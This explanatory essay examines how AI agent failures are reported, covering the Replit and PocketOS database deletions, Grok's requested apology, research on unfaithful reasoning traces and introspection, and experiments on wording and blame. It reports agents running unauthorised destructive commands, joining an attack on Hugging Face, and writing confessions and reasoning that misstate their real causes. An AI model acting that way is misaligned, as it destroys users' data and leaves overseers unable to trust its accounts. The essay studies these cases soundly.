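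News outlets mostly treated the four statements as a single confession. Fortune reported that the agent "admitted" to running unauthorised commands and to "panicking in response to empty queries", as if both were equally well established. SFist (2025) cited the agent's messages as its source for the panic in the article, but stated the panic as fact in the headline. Analytics India Magazine reported that "there was no way to reverse the operation" and cited "the AI's own logs" as confirmation. Those logs appear to have been the chat replies in Lemkin's screenshots, which are not independent evidence in the way a real activity log would be.

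The error then spread to the OECD monitor's entry on the incident, which lists "permanent data loss" among the consequences, though Lemkin had recovered the data. The entry's claim of a cover-up is also doubtful, because Lemkin complained about fake data the day before he reported the deletion, and that complaint was about bugs.

Lemkin sensibly decided not to rely on the agent's word about the database if the same thing happened again. He told Fortune that he "would have challenged that".

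### An apology written to order

In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a sexualised image of two young girls on the social network X at a user's request. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, the company sent its automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". But Grok's account on X had posted a message to the "Community" that expressed deep regret, attributed the incident to "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter.

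Another user had asked Grok for that message. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) reproduces the request to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". It also reproduces Grok's response to a request for "a defiant non-apology": "It's just pixels, and if you can't handle innovation, maybe log off." Only the apology made the news, though neither message is better evidence than the other of what Grok "felt" or what xAI intended.

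*Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) traces how a post by Grok spread through the news. Reuters apparently took the post for a fuller statement from the company, and its headline began "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images". Other outlets seem to have adapted the Reuters story. CNBC reported that the bot was "fixing" the lapses. A subheading in The Guardian read "xAI says it is working to improve systems", which turned text that a stranger had requested from a chatbot into a corporate commitment, although xAI had promised nothing. Reuters later amended its story and headline.

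Ball thinks journalists saw what they expected to see, a regretful statement from an account that looked official, and says his own outlet got it wrong too. The technology reporter Casey Newton, quoted in Lorenz's *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?* (2026), has some sympathy for reporters whose only other material was an insult. The lack of other material explains why they used the post, but not why they left out the request that produced it.

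News reports were leaving out the prompt before the Grok story. The Present Age's *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, by Parker Molloy, describes a Wall Street Journal alert from July 2025 about ChatGPT's "stunning moment of self reflection". ChatGPT had encouraged a man's delusions, and his mother had asked it to "please self-report what went wrong". That wording presupposes that something went wrong and that the software can identify it.

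### What the model has to go on

Suppose the head of engineering in the deleted-table example asks the agent, "Why did you delete the customer table?" The agent produces its answer in roughly these steps:

1. The scaffolding collects the text of the session, which includes the request, the commands, their results and the agent's earlier messages. In a long session a summary may have replaced the older parts, and the reasoning trace may be missing.
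2. The scaffolding adds the new question at the end.
3. The model processes all of this text and calculates how probable each possible next word or word fragment is.
4. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete.

When the agent explains the deletion, it does not look up the cause. The session text shows which command the agent sent, but not why that command came out as more probable than the alternatives. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes an explanation as a separate, later computation that is not guaranteed to draw on whatever drove the decision. The model might instead put together a plausible story from the session text.

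Human writing is full of accidents in which somebody panicked, ignored the warning signs and was sorry afterwards, and an agent can draw on these when it explains its own failure. Training for human approval probably makes such an account more likely, since an angry user will like contrition better than "the cause can't be determined from this record".

In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS and then wrote a convincing "confession". gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) quotes several sentences from it, including "I guessed instead of verifying" and "I didn't read Railway's docs on volume behavior across environments" (Railway hosted the database). The agent could have taken the sentence about the docs from the log, if the log showed no command opening them. The sentence about guessing is a claim about how the agent reached its decision. According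 to a commentary from the technical publisher O'Reilly, the account implied reasoning "not evident during the actual operation itself". The agent already knew the outcome when it wrote the confession, and any competent engineer or other model could have written much the same one from the same log.

### Testing stated reasons

To test whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones, researchers need to know the real ones in advance. They usually ask the model the same question with and without a hint about the answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In the studies reviewed in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Chen and colleagues (2025), summarised in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), found that models trained to reason at length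 before answering also rarely mention the hints.

The omissions depend on whether the influence was harmful or helpful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In its reasoning traces, the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time.

Information about the cause can be present inside the model before it writes any reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026; also summarised in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Before the first word of reasoning, the probes predicted this as well as a second language model could after reading the entire trace.

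A model can also report something correctly without having acted on it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), an agent moved through a grid with walls, doors and keys. It walked into a wall in three cases, and each time the model, when questioned separately, correctly reported that the way was blocked. Three cases are very few, but they resemble what the British researchers found when Mythos 5 answered that an attack would harm real people and attacked anyway. They also show the problem with taking "I knew I shouldn't have" as an explanation, because the answer may draw on information that played no part in the act.

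Fluent self-criticism isn't a sign of good judgement either. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, had six models match three handwritten exam answers to the ages of their writers, then revealed the correct matches and asked for an explanation in 603 sessions. The model with the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence named its own stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations. The study shows that a model can diagnose its error well and still be the worst at the task, but with only three texts on one topic, it can't show how common this is.

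### Testing reports of inner states

"I panicked" reports an inner state rather than a reason. Researchers have tested whether models can report their inner states accurately by planting a state and asking about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the activity of several Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. They can't have worked it out from their own words, because they did so before writing anything related to it. Lindsey calls this limited introspective awareness and stresses that failures "remain the norm".

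Another of Lindsey's experiments bears on confessions. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply as if the model had written it, then asked whether the model had meant to. By default, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity just before that reply, it accepted the word as intended. So the model seems to draw on its earlier internal activity when it answers such a question. But it also claimed an intention it had never had, since Lindsey had chosen the word.

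Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the 20 per cent shows what it seems to. A model could detect something unusual without detecting that its internal activity had been altered. They added trials in which nothing was injected and an ordinary prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four openly available models often reported an injection in those trials too, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish an injection from the effect of a prompt. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, so the result weakens that evidence but does not refute it.

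Other work suggests that models have some access to their own states. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the researchers injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking about it. The transcript was identical with and without the injection, so any difference in the answers had to come from internal activity left over from earlier. Injected concepts shifted the responses by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for random noise of the same strength. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection and where it says the injection occurred. The popular claim that a model's account of itself is always made up from the transcript is therefore too strong. But a model's ability to name a planted concept doesn't show that an agent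 can explain why it deleted a database.

Models' reports of their feelings are especially unreliable when the wording around them changes. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four leading models of late 2025 an impossible job, submitting data to a checker that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, the model had to describe its state and rate its distress from 1 to 7. One of its tools was described as relieving "processing strain" and returning the system to neutral, but it did nothing. After using it, the models rated their distress 1.17 points lower on average. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" with a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" with a rating of 3, though the job was still impossible. A tool with a neutral description produced smaller drops, and none in Opus 4.5. Two of the models still showed the effect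 when told to ignore the soothing language.

Szeider allows for a less dismissive reading, in which the description worked like a placebo and the models accurately reported a real change in their state. This is possible given the internal emotion patterns that Sofroniew and colleagues found at Anthropic. Either way, the ratings did not show how the job was going. *Don't Ask* (2026) adds that asking for a rating can itself disturb the state being rated. Lemkin's questions came after the deletion and described it as a violation, so they presumably had a stronger influence than one line about a tool.

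People invent reasons too, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in a classic 1977 paper. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings, tended to prefer the pair on the right, and said they chose it for its quality. So a machine's invented explanations don't prove that it has no mind, but that doesn't make them trustworthy. Accident investigators avoid relying on a human operator's account of his own motives when they can. With a model they have one advantage, because an engineer can restore the agent's record to the moment before a leading question and ask again in different words, whereas a person would remember the first question.

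### When a self-report is evidence

Some critics of the Grok coverage overcorrect. Techdirt holds that no language model ever admits to anything, and Molloy writes that ChatGPT "doesn't have behavior. It has outputs." An output is not a company statement, but an agent's outputs include its commands, and the text it writes before a command may be the best evidence anyone has. Without the reasoning traces, METR could have said little about why agents attacked Hugging Face. The title of a 2025 METR post, cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), says such reasoning "may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'".

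The value of an agent's account depends most on when it was written. Text written after an act can't have caused it, and the outcome is already known by then. Text written beforehand can be a cause, because it becomes part of the input from which the model produces its next command. The Hugging Face agent cited its peers' example before joining the attack, which is real evidence about why it joined. What a trace mentions is better evidence than what it omits, because models often leave influences out. For example, the scorer may have mattered even if the trace never mentions it.

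The account should also match the commands in the log. If an agent claims to have looked for a backup and the log contains no such search, the rest of its account deserves little trust. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because anyone who has read the log can write an account that fits it. Investigators could give the same log to an unrelated model and ask it to explain the failure. If its explanation is just as good, the agent's own account adds nothing. Song and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on grammar and found that models' judgements about sentences matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

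A model's behaviour can sometimes replace its self-report as evidence. In a copyright suit against Google, the publishers Hachette and Cengage quote Google's chatbot Gemini as having "confirmed" that a novel was in its training data. Ball objects that a model can't look up what it was trained on. The publishers' lawyers answer that they also have long word-for-word passages from Gemini, and those would be good evidence even if Gemini had denied being trained on the text.

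A usable account should stay consistent when the question is rephrased. Szeider suggests that this consistency is a sounder signal than the self-report itself. An investigator might ask fresh copies of the agent "What happened?", "Why did you panic?" and "Why was this the right decision?" and compare their answers. Grok's apology would have failed this test at the first attempt. Consistency isn't enough, however, because a model can keep making the same mistake, as Mythos 5 did about whether the maintainer was real.

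The most demanding check is to replay the session with the supposed cause changed, as in the Mythos 5 investigation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) treats a model's description of itself as meaningful only if it predicts what the model does elsewhere, and the same standard suits failure reports. The Replit agent linked its panic to empty query results. An engineer could replay the session repeatedly with queries that return ordinary data and count how often the agent still destroyed the database. If it did so much less often than with empty results, the agent's account would have identified a real cause. The account might still have been correct by luck, since *What Would Falsify It?* is right that no transcript can show whether an explanation drew on the thing it names. Someone trying to prevent another deletion doesn't need to settle that question. The result would justify writing that the agent deleted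 the data because its queries came back empty, but writing that it "panicked" would need separate evidence.

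## What readers come to believe about the system

Most people who read that an agent panicked will never see its log or a replay, but they may still form beliefs about how capable the system is, why it failed and whether other systems will fail too. Human-like wording could change these beliefs in more than one direction. "The agent lied" might lower a reader's trust in the agent, or raise the reader's opinion of its abilities, because lying takes some skill. Freire and colleagues list 21 concerns about anthropomorphism, but experiments are needed to find out which of them come true. Most of the experiments so far use chatbots or invented products, and few use reports of real agent failures.

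### How capable and trustworthy it seems

For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie and colleagues invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two personal assistants or two drone systems. They wrote two short pitches for each product, one with human-like language and one without. In one plain version, "powered by artificial intelligence" became "powered by automatic pattern matching". The 954 participants saw one randomly chosen product of each pair in human-like wording and the other in plain wording. They then said which product they would trust more for their own use, which they thought would give its users better output, or both.

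People chose the human-like pitches 2,544 times out of 4,985 on personal trust (51.0 per cent) and 2,529 times out of 4,968 on output (50.9 per cent). Neither figure differs significantly from the half expected if the wording made no difference. The sampling error is about 1.4 points either way, so this kind of wording probably has no large overall effect on such choices.

An average near half can result from effects that cancel out. In the first of the two studies, participants asked which product they would personally trust chose the one with the human-like pitch 57 per cent of the time for recommender systems, but only 43 per cent of the time for drones. Mental verbs such as "know" and "decide" seemed to do best, but the advantage disappeared when Inie and colleagues then used those verbs to describe tutoring and shopping products. Metaphors from biology, such as "neural nets", had no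 consistent effect. In the first study, they made one legal product less popular and its direct rival slightly more popular. Some of these differences may be due to chance. Five of the 32 pairwise comparisons in the two studies looked significant, and one or two would be expected to by chance alone.

The design also limits how far the result applies to failure reports. Participants had to pick one product even if they distrusted both, and some said they had chosen the lesser of two evils. They didn't see any output or read about an accident. The plain wording also misled a few of them. One participant, who had read the "pattern matching" description of an assistant called Cameron, wrote of trusting it with data "more than any AI", apparently without realising that Cameron was an AI. A failure report that avoids every human-like term could similarly leave readers unaware that an AI system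 was involved.

Inie and colleagues compared four kinds of wording, but none included emotion words such as "panicked" or moral words such as "lied", which cause much of the dispute over failure reports. "Schemed" might increase trust in an agent's competence and "panicked" might reduce it, but people's choices between product pitches can't show whether either effect occurs.

Readers of a failure report learn about an AI system's mistake, and people judge such mistakes by how hard the task would be for a person. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), Raux and Dreyfuss report that people infer too much from an AI system's failures at tasks humans find easy and from its successes at tasks they find hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites a similar result by Papenmeier and colleagues, whose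 participants thought a predictive model was less accurate when it made errors on tasks described as "easy" than on tasks described as "difficult" or "impossible".

Obeying an instruction to change nothing is easy for a person, so a reader of the Replit story may conclude that the agent is no good at anything. A reader of the Hugging Face story may conclude that the agent is good at everything. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't, and that they tend to overestimate its performance relative to their own. Both conclusions would mislead readers about a system that can break into a server and also mistake a live database for a test one. Human-like wording might make such errors worse by encouraging readers to compare the agent with a person, but none of these three studies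 was designed to test that.

### Why it failed

People give more than one kind of cause when they explain an AI system's bad behaviour. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts. Only about a third brought up bad behaviour when describing what language models are and how they use them. When Banks asked directly how these systems can be bad, all but two gave an example, ranging from false information and bias to making people lazy. Seventeen of the 28 also pointed to the way humans use the systems, which one participant called "a people problem".

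Banks then showed them mock screenshots of a chatbot committing seven kinds of moral violation. In one, which is fairly close to an agent failure, a military user asks for advice based on the weather, and the AI bypasses the user and sends its analysis to senior officers. Twenty participants called this bad behaviour, mostly because the AI had acted without permission. They used more language about independent action and intention here than in the other scenarios. One participant defended the AI, saying "he was trying to do that for the safety of the team members."

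In another scenario, the AI tells a user who wants help structuring a paper that "logical consistency is a prison". Twenty-five participants called this bad, more than in the military case. Many said the AI was arguing or forcing its ideas on the user, but others suspected that somebody had hacked it or trained it poorly, or that it had simply "gone haywire". In a third scenario, the AI reveals that it has been using a person's chat history to improve itself and increase profits. Only six participants considered this plainly bad, and some said the user should have known better.

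The same group of people therefore explained bad behaviour by an intention, a defect or a human decision, depending on the case. Across the scenarios, they also repeatedly complained that the AI hadn't done what the user asked. This is some evidence that people still look for faults and for the humans involved when an AI system speaks like a person. But the scenarios themselves supplied motives. In the military case, for example, the AI declares, "My analysis is superior." A participant who read only that the software had sent a file to the wrong address might have talked less about what it was trying to do.

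Banks didn't compare different wordings, so the interviews can't show how much wording matters. The sample was small and leaned liberal, and Banks used ChatGPT to help write the scenarios. The interviews do give a reason to think that readers bring their own explanations. Someone who reads "The agent panicked and deleted the customer table" might take panic as the cause, or might interpret the sentence as "the software malfunctioned" and wonder who had given the agent the password. No study described here gave readers two accounts of the same agent failure and asked them what had caused it.

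### Whether other systems will fail too

There is much better evidence on how far people generalise from one failure. For *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people, fixing their plans before collecting the data. In the first, participants read a shortened news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas, whose state-allotted home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32 after a recalculation. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the calculation and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky.

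The table gives the average ratings from this study and three others on the same plan.

| Failure in the story | Participants | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care hours cut in Arkansas | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Benefits miscalculated in the UK | 300 people matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| False fraud accusations in Michigan | 202 people in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |
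| Unemployment benefits miscalculated in Michigan | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 |

The gap is moderate but consistent, at about half a point or a little more each time, and people who work in technology showed it too. In the fourth study, everyone first read that 35 to 40 per cent of such calculations are wrong on average, so different guesses about the usual error rate are unlikely to explain the gap. Participants who scored higher on a 16-question quiz about AI and algorithms generalised just as much as those who scored lower.

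Longoni and colleagues trace the gap to a belief that algorithms are all alike. Participants rated algorithms as more alike than people doing the same work (5.60 against 4.46 on a seven-point scale), and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap. They also attributed the algorithm's decision to internal causes more than they did the person's, but that did not explain why they generalised. When the researchers told participants that the members of the group had little in common, the extra generalisation disappeared.

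These experiments compared an algorithm with a person in otherwise identical stories, so they don't show how describing the same system in different ways affects readers. Human-like wording could plausibly make readers generalise either more or less from one system's failure. An agent that is given a name and described as having a bad day may seem like an individual, and people generalise less from individuals. But a headline like "Rogue AI deletes syllabus" refers to AI as a whole, which may lead readers to generalise more. The choice between "AI" and "Replit's coding agent" in a headline may well matter more than the choice of verb.

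Generalising from one failure is sometimes reasonable. Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies buy or build their systems separately, so one agency's faulty algorithm is weak evidence about another's. But AI agents from different companies often run on the same model. If the model's training caused a failure, every product that uses the model may share the weakness, whereas a failure caused by a reused password is no evidence about other companies' agents. Readers can't tell how many other systems to distrust unless the report gives the cause.

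There is less evidence about fear than about any of these beliefs. Some of Banks's participants mentioned AI taking over the world, and others compared an AI that locked a worker out of leisure apps to *1984* or to the Borg, the machine-like villains in Star Trek. Menacing stories seem to come to mind easily. But nobody measured the participants' fear before and after they read about an incident, so we can't tell from the interviews whether reports of agent failures frighten people, or whether "the agents died" frightens them more than "the runs ended".

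### One percentage for many kinds of failure

In September 2026, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (The News International, 2026) reported a survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries. TechRadar ran nearly the same headline, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026), with the summary "Don't say Skynet", a reference to the murderous computer network in the Terminator films. The finding was milder than the headlines, as 53 per cent of the British officers, and 31 per cent across all eight countries, had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers.

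An AI agent can break company policy in many ways. It might give a customer too large a refund because nobody entered the limit, send data to an unapproved service because an employee told it to, follow instructions hidden in an attacker's email, or work its way round a block. Each needs a different repair, and only the last resembles what most people mean by "going rogue", but an information officer who answered yes could have meant any of them. The News International's article goes further, reporting that 68 per cent of the British officers would need more than a day to detect a "malicious" AI, although a policy violation doesn't establish a malicious motive.

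The usage is common elsewhere. *AI agents behaving badly*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, warns of the risk of an agent "going rogue" just after describing one that deleted a Greek photographer's files when he wanted them sorted. The photographer said he was partly to blame for trusting it so much.

The percentage also says little about how often agents fail, because one incident is enough for a yes. Suppose that every agent has a 1.5 per cent chance of ever breaking policy, independently of the others. For a company with *n* agents, the chance of at least one violation is

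P = 1 − 0.985ⁿ

This comes to 31 per cent with 25 agents and 53 per cent with 50. In this invented example, British firms could match the survey's figures just by running twice as many agents as firms elsewhere, even if their agents were no worse. The number of agents does seem to be a concern, since 87 per cent of the British officers surveyed called the rapid spread of agents through their companies a challenge.

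The Harris Poll carried out the survey for Dataiku, a software company with a commercial interest in the answer. In March, Dataiku (2026) had announced a product for governing agents, and LeMagIT's *Agent Management* (2026) reported the day after the headlines that the company was preparing the product's general release. This gives the sponsor a reason to prefer a broad question, though it doesn't make the figures false. The British sample may also have been small. An earlier Harris Poll for Dataiku included only 75 British information officers, according to IT Brief New Zealand, and a sample of that size would give the 53 per cent figure a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

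Other surveys that year used other loose terms and got very different results. In June, Economist Enterprise (2026), supported by the data-security company Rubrik, reported that 98 per cent of organisations had experienced a "disruptive agent-related incident". *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026), published on 1 September, reported a survey by the research firm EMA. Readers who assumed that all three surveys counted rogue agents would conclude that the problem had shrunk by two thirds over the summer.

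## Whom people blame: the experiments

Critics of human-like wording worry a great deal about blame. Freire and colleagues describe an extreme case in which companies escape blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". They also mention that people might demand punishment for the software, such as deleting a "rogue" chatbot, and forget the humans who control it. Both worries assume a blame shift, meaning that readers blame people or companies less when a report presents the AI system as an agent. Finding that readers blame the software more isn't enough to show a blame shift, because they can blame the software and the company at the same time.

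### How people decide whom to blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, break blame down into a series of questions. Someone who notices that an event has violated a norm asks whether a person or group caused it. If nobody did, they may feel angry or sad, but they have no one to blame. If somebody did, they ask whether that person acted intentionally. An intentional act draws less blame if the person had a good reason for it than if they had a bad one. Blame for an unintentional act depends on whether the person had a duty to prevent the event and whether they were able to. The order matters because some questions depend on the answers to others. For example, nobody needs to ask about intention if no agent caused the event, as Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) pointed out in an earlier version of the theory.

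In the invented case of the deleted customer table, the engineer who reused one password for the test and live databases didn't intend the deletion. Blame therefore depends on whether the engineer should have prevented it and could have. Both are true here, since separate passwords are ordinary good practice and easy to set up. "The agent deleted the table" names the software as the cause. "The agent lied about the backup" also gives the software an intention, so readers may judge its motives and never ask who could have prevented the accident.

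After judging the agent, readers may still ask the same questions about the engineer and the company, because the theory doesn't assume a fixed amount of blame. The theory explains how blame could shift but doesn't predict that it will.

Malle and colleagues also distinguish blame from anger. People can be angry at the weather, or angry without knowing why, but they are expected to have grounds for blaming another person. Spellman replies in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that judgements of blame and judgements of cause may influence each other. If so, a moral word in a headline could affect how readers interpret the technical facts further down.

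Mind perception is the degree to which people see a thing as able to think and plan, or to feel. It matters most to the question about intention, because a thing without a mind can't intend anything. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, argues that the capacity to feel also matters, because understanding other people's feelings helps someone grasp how their actions affect others. People tend to credit AI systems with some ability to plan and almost no ability to feel, so a report that attributes feelings to an AI could change their judgement more than one that attributes plans to it.

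### Accidents with a human cause

The evidence that grammar affects blame comes from studies of accidents that didn't involve computers. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) had 236 Stanford students read about Mrs. Smith, whose napkin touched a candle in a restaurant and started a fire. In one version, she "toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth". In the other, "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited". On a blame scale from 1 to 7, readers of the first version rated her 4.83 on average, and readers of the second rated her 4.01. Readers of the first version also wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 damage, an average of $935 compared with $689.

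In a second experiment, 179 students also learned how much an independent panel had blamed Mrs. Smith. The panel's verdict strongly affected the payment, but the wording still changed it by $153. The grammar could therefore affect the penalty without readers forming their own view of her blame.

The third experiment used an event that nearly everyone already knew about, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. The 589 participants divided the blame among Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Those who read that he "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice" gave Timberlake 39 per cent of the blame, while those who read that the snap unfastened and the bodice tore gave him 30. The extra blame for Timberlake came almost entirely from the share given to chance, which was 34 per cent in the first version and 43 in the second; Jackson's share hardly changed.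 The effect held even among people who watched the video.

In *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) repeated the first two experiments with a large American sample and got the same results. With Croatian students and a Croatian text, they found a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment. In *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*, Posavec tested more accidents in Croatian and found an effect on blame for only some of them and no effect on the penalty for any. The effect seems reliable in English, but it may not hold in every language or for every accident.

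Fausey and Boroditsky also looked at records of 197,745 trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Cases whose records included "killed" ended in a guilty verdict 65 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for "died". This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because witnesses may have said "killed" when the defendant's guilt was already plain.

These experiments compare sentences with and without a human doer. They suggest that people would blame the company more after reading "The company left one password on both databases" than after reading "Both databases had the same password". They don't show how people assign blame when software is the subject, because an AI agent is neither a person like Mrs. Smith nor a thing like her candle.

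### Software as the subject of the sentence

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested that case with 122 students at the University of South Carolina. The students read that "Dr. A.I.", a language model made by the company Health A.I., had recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people went to hospital and one died. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried" to give accurate advice from "what it knew" about its users, and "made an error". The instrument version introduced the company first, as the model's creator, and described the advice as based on "the company's data". The versions therefore differed in mental verbs and the company's prominence as well as in grammar.

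Students then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients separately, from 1 to 100. The averages barely differed:

| Rated party | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

Petersen and Almor warn that these averages are a poor summary, because many students chose 0, 50 or 100. They therefore used a statistical model suited to such uneven ratings and let the effect of the wording vary with each student's reported experience of AI. In this model, less experienced students held the AI more responsible when they had read the agent version. More experienced students did not, and if anything held it less responsible. Their explanation is that people who have no idea how a system works adopt whatever picture the wording suggests. Experience was relative here, since the average self-rating was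 about 20 out of 100 and the most common answer was 0. The study provides little evidence about how engineers would read a failure report.

Petersen and Almor also report that students at every level of experience held the company less responsible in the agent version, and that this effect was stronger among the more experienced. This would be the most direct evidence that wording alone can reduce the blame a company receives, but the result is fragile and needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it. If students at every level had held the company less responsible, its average rating should have been lower in the agent version, but it was almost three points higher. The two relevant terms in the model for the company also have opposite signs, a pattern that Petersen and Almor interpret in the model for the AI as an effect that reverses with experience.

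Petersen's doctoral dissertation, *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought* (2025), reports that agentive wording can raise the responsibility people assign to AI for both good and bad outcomes. However, *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, a Vanderbilt University thesis, found no significant difference in blame between humanised and mechanical descriptions of an AI adviser. Its participants read about an adviser on a healthcare platform whose wrong medical advice cost a user money. Participants who themselves credited the AI adviser with deeper human qualities did blame the platform less, but this is a correlation, and such people may differ from others in many ways.

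### Names, hobbies and minds

Joo tried a stronger treatment than changing the grammar, in three studies based on real AI failures. In the first, 180 people read about incidents such as a photo service labelling Black people as gorillas. They rated how much of a mind the AI had and divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point on the seven-point mind scale was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 points less for the company.

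In Joo's second study, some of the 163 participants read that a university had developed Tay, an AI that decided the order in which medical workers received vaccines. The text included a biography describing Tay as "a tall 30-year-old male" who liked coffee, owned a dog and enjoyed hiking. Others read about an unnamed program. On seven-point scales, the biography raised the average mind rating from 2.3 to 3.0 and blame for the AI by about two thirds of a point. This time people rated each party separately, and blame for the company, the programmer and the government tended to rise slightly, though not significantly.

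In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. In one version, the AI was called Tony, could "make intentional decisions" and liked playing the guitar. Joo again asked participants to divide 100 per cent of the blame, and those who read about Tony gave the company a smaller share, as before, and the AI a larger one. Both results were only just significant in one-sided tests, which look for a change in only one direction, and neither would have reached the usual threshold in an ordinary two-sided test.

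The studies fairly consistently support the claim that people blame an AI more when it seems to have a mind. However, the treatment included details that failure reports don't contain, such as the AI having a dog. People also assign responsibility to an AI without seeing much of a mind in it. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that people strongly regarded AI assistants as tools but still saw them as sharing responsibility with their users. The assistants received more credit than blame.

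### Shares and separate ratings

Joo found a fall in blame for the company in the two studies where people had to divide 100 per cent, and none in the study where they rated each party separately. Dividing a total can produce such a fall by arithmetic alone. If *A* is the blame for the AI and *C* the blame for the company, then

company's share = *C* / (*A* + *C*)

Suppose people rate blame on separate scales from 0 to 100, and give the AI 20 points and the company 80. The company's share of the total blame is 80 / 100, or 80 per cent. If a report then makes the AI seem more human and raises the AI's score to 50, the company's share falls to 80 / 130, or about 62 per cent, even though its own score is still 80.

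A researcher who collects only shares can't tell this case from two others:

| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the company | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change in wording | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| Company blamed as much as before | 50 | 80 | 62% |
| Company blamed less | 40 | 64 | 62% |
| Company blamed more | 56 | 90 | 62% |

Only the change in the third row is a shift in blame. The results of Joo's first and third studies are compatible with all three changes, and Joo advises caution because the results depend so much on how participants expressed blame.

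Arithmetic may not fully explain Joo's data. If the AI's share of blame rises and nothing else changes, every other party's share should shrink in proportion to its size. In the first study, the company's share fell by about three quarters of the amount the AI's share rose, while the shares of the programmer and the government did not fall significantly. If the change were purely proportional, the company would have started with about three quarters of the blame that people didn't give to the AI. So people may have excused the company in particular, but we can't be sure from shares alone.

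Separate ratings have a weakness too, because nothing stops an angry reader from giving every party seven out of seven. Rating several parties side by side may also encourage comparison. *The Double Standard of Ownership* raises this possibility about its own experiments on authorities and subordinates, and suggests that people asked about only one party might blame it more, because it would be the only one they could rate.

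Whether to measure blame in shares or in separate ratings depends on how the blame will be used. A jury dividing a fixed sum of damages works in shares, so a fall in the company's share from 80 to 62 per cent saves it money even if the jurors think no better of it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) used mock jurors to examine who receives the software's share when jurors are no longer allowed to blame it. Separate ratings are more useful for a regulator deciding whether to investigate, or a customer deciding whether to leave, because neither has a fixed total to divide.

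### The user and the maker

AI systems have individual people behind them as well as companies, and blame can move from one person to another. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold an algorithm-generated portrait for $432,500. All the money went to the French art collective that had selected, printed and marketed the picture, and none to Robbie Barrat, a teenager whose code the collective had apparently reused. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies based on the case. The stories used in the studies ended with either a successful sale or a fine for breaking copyright law, so the studies cover blame as well as credit.

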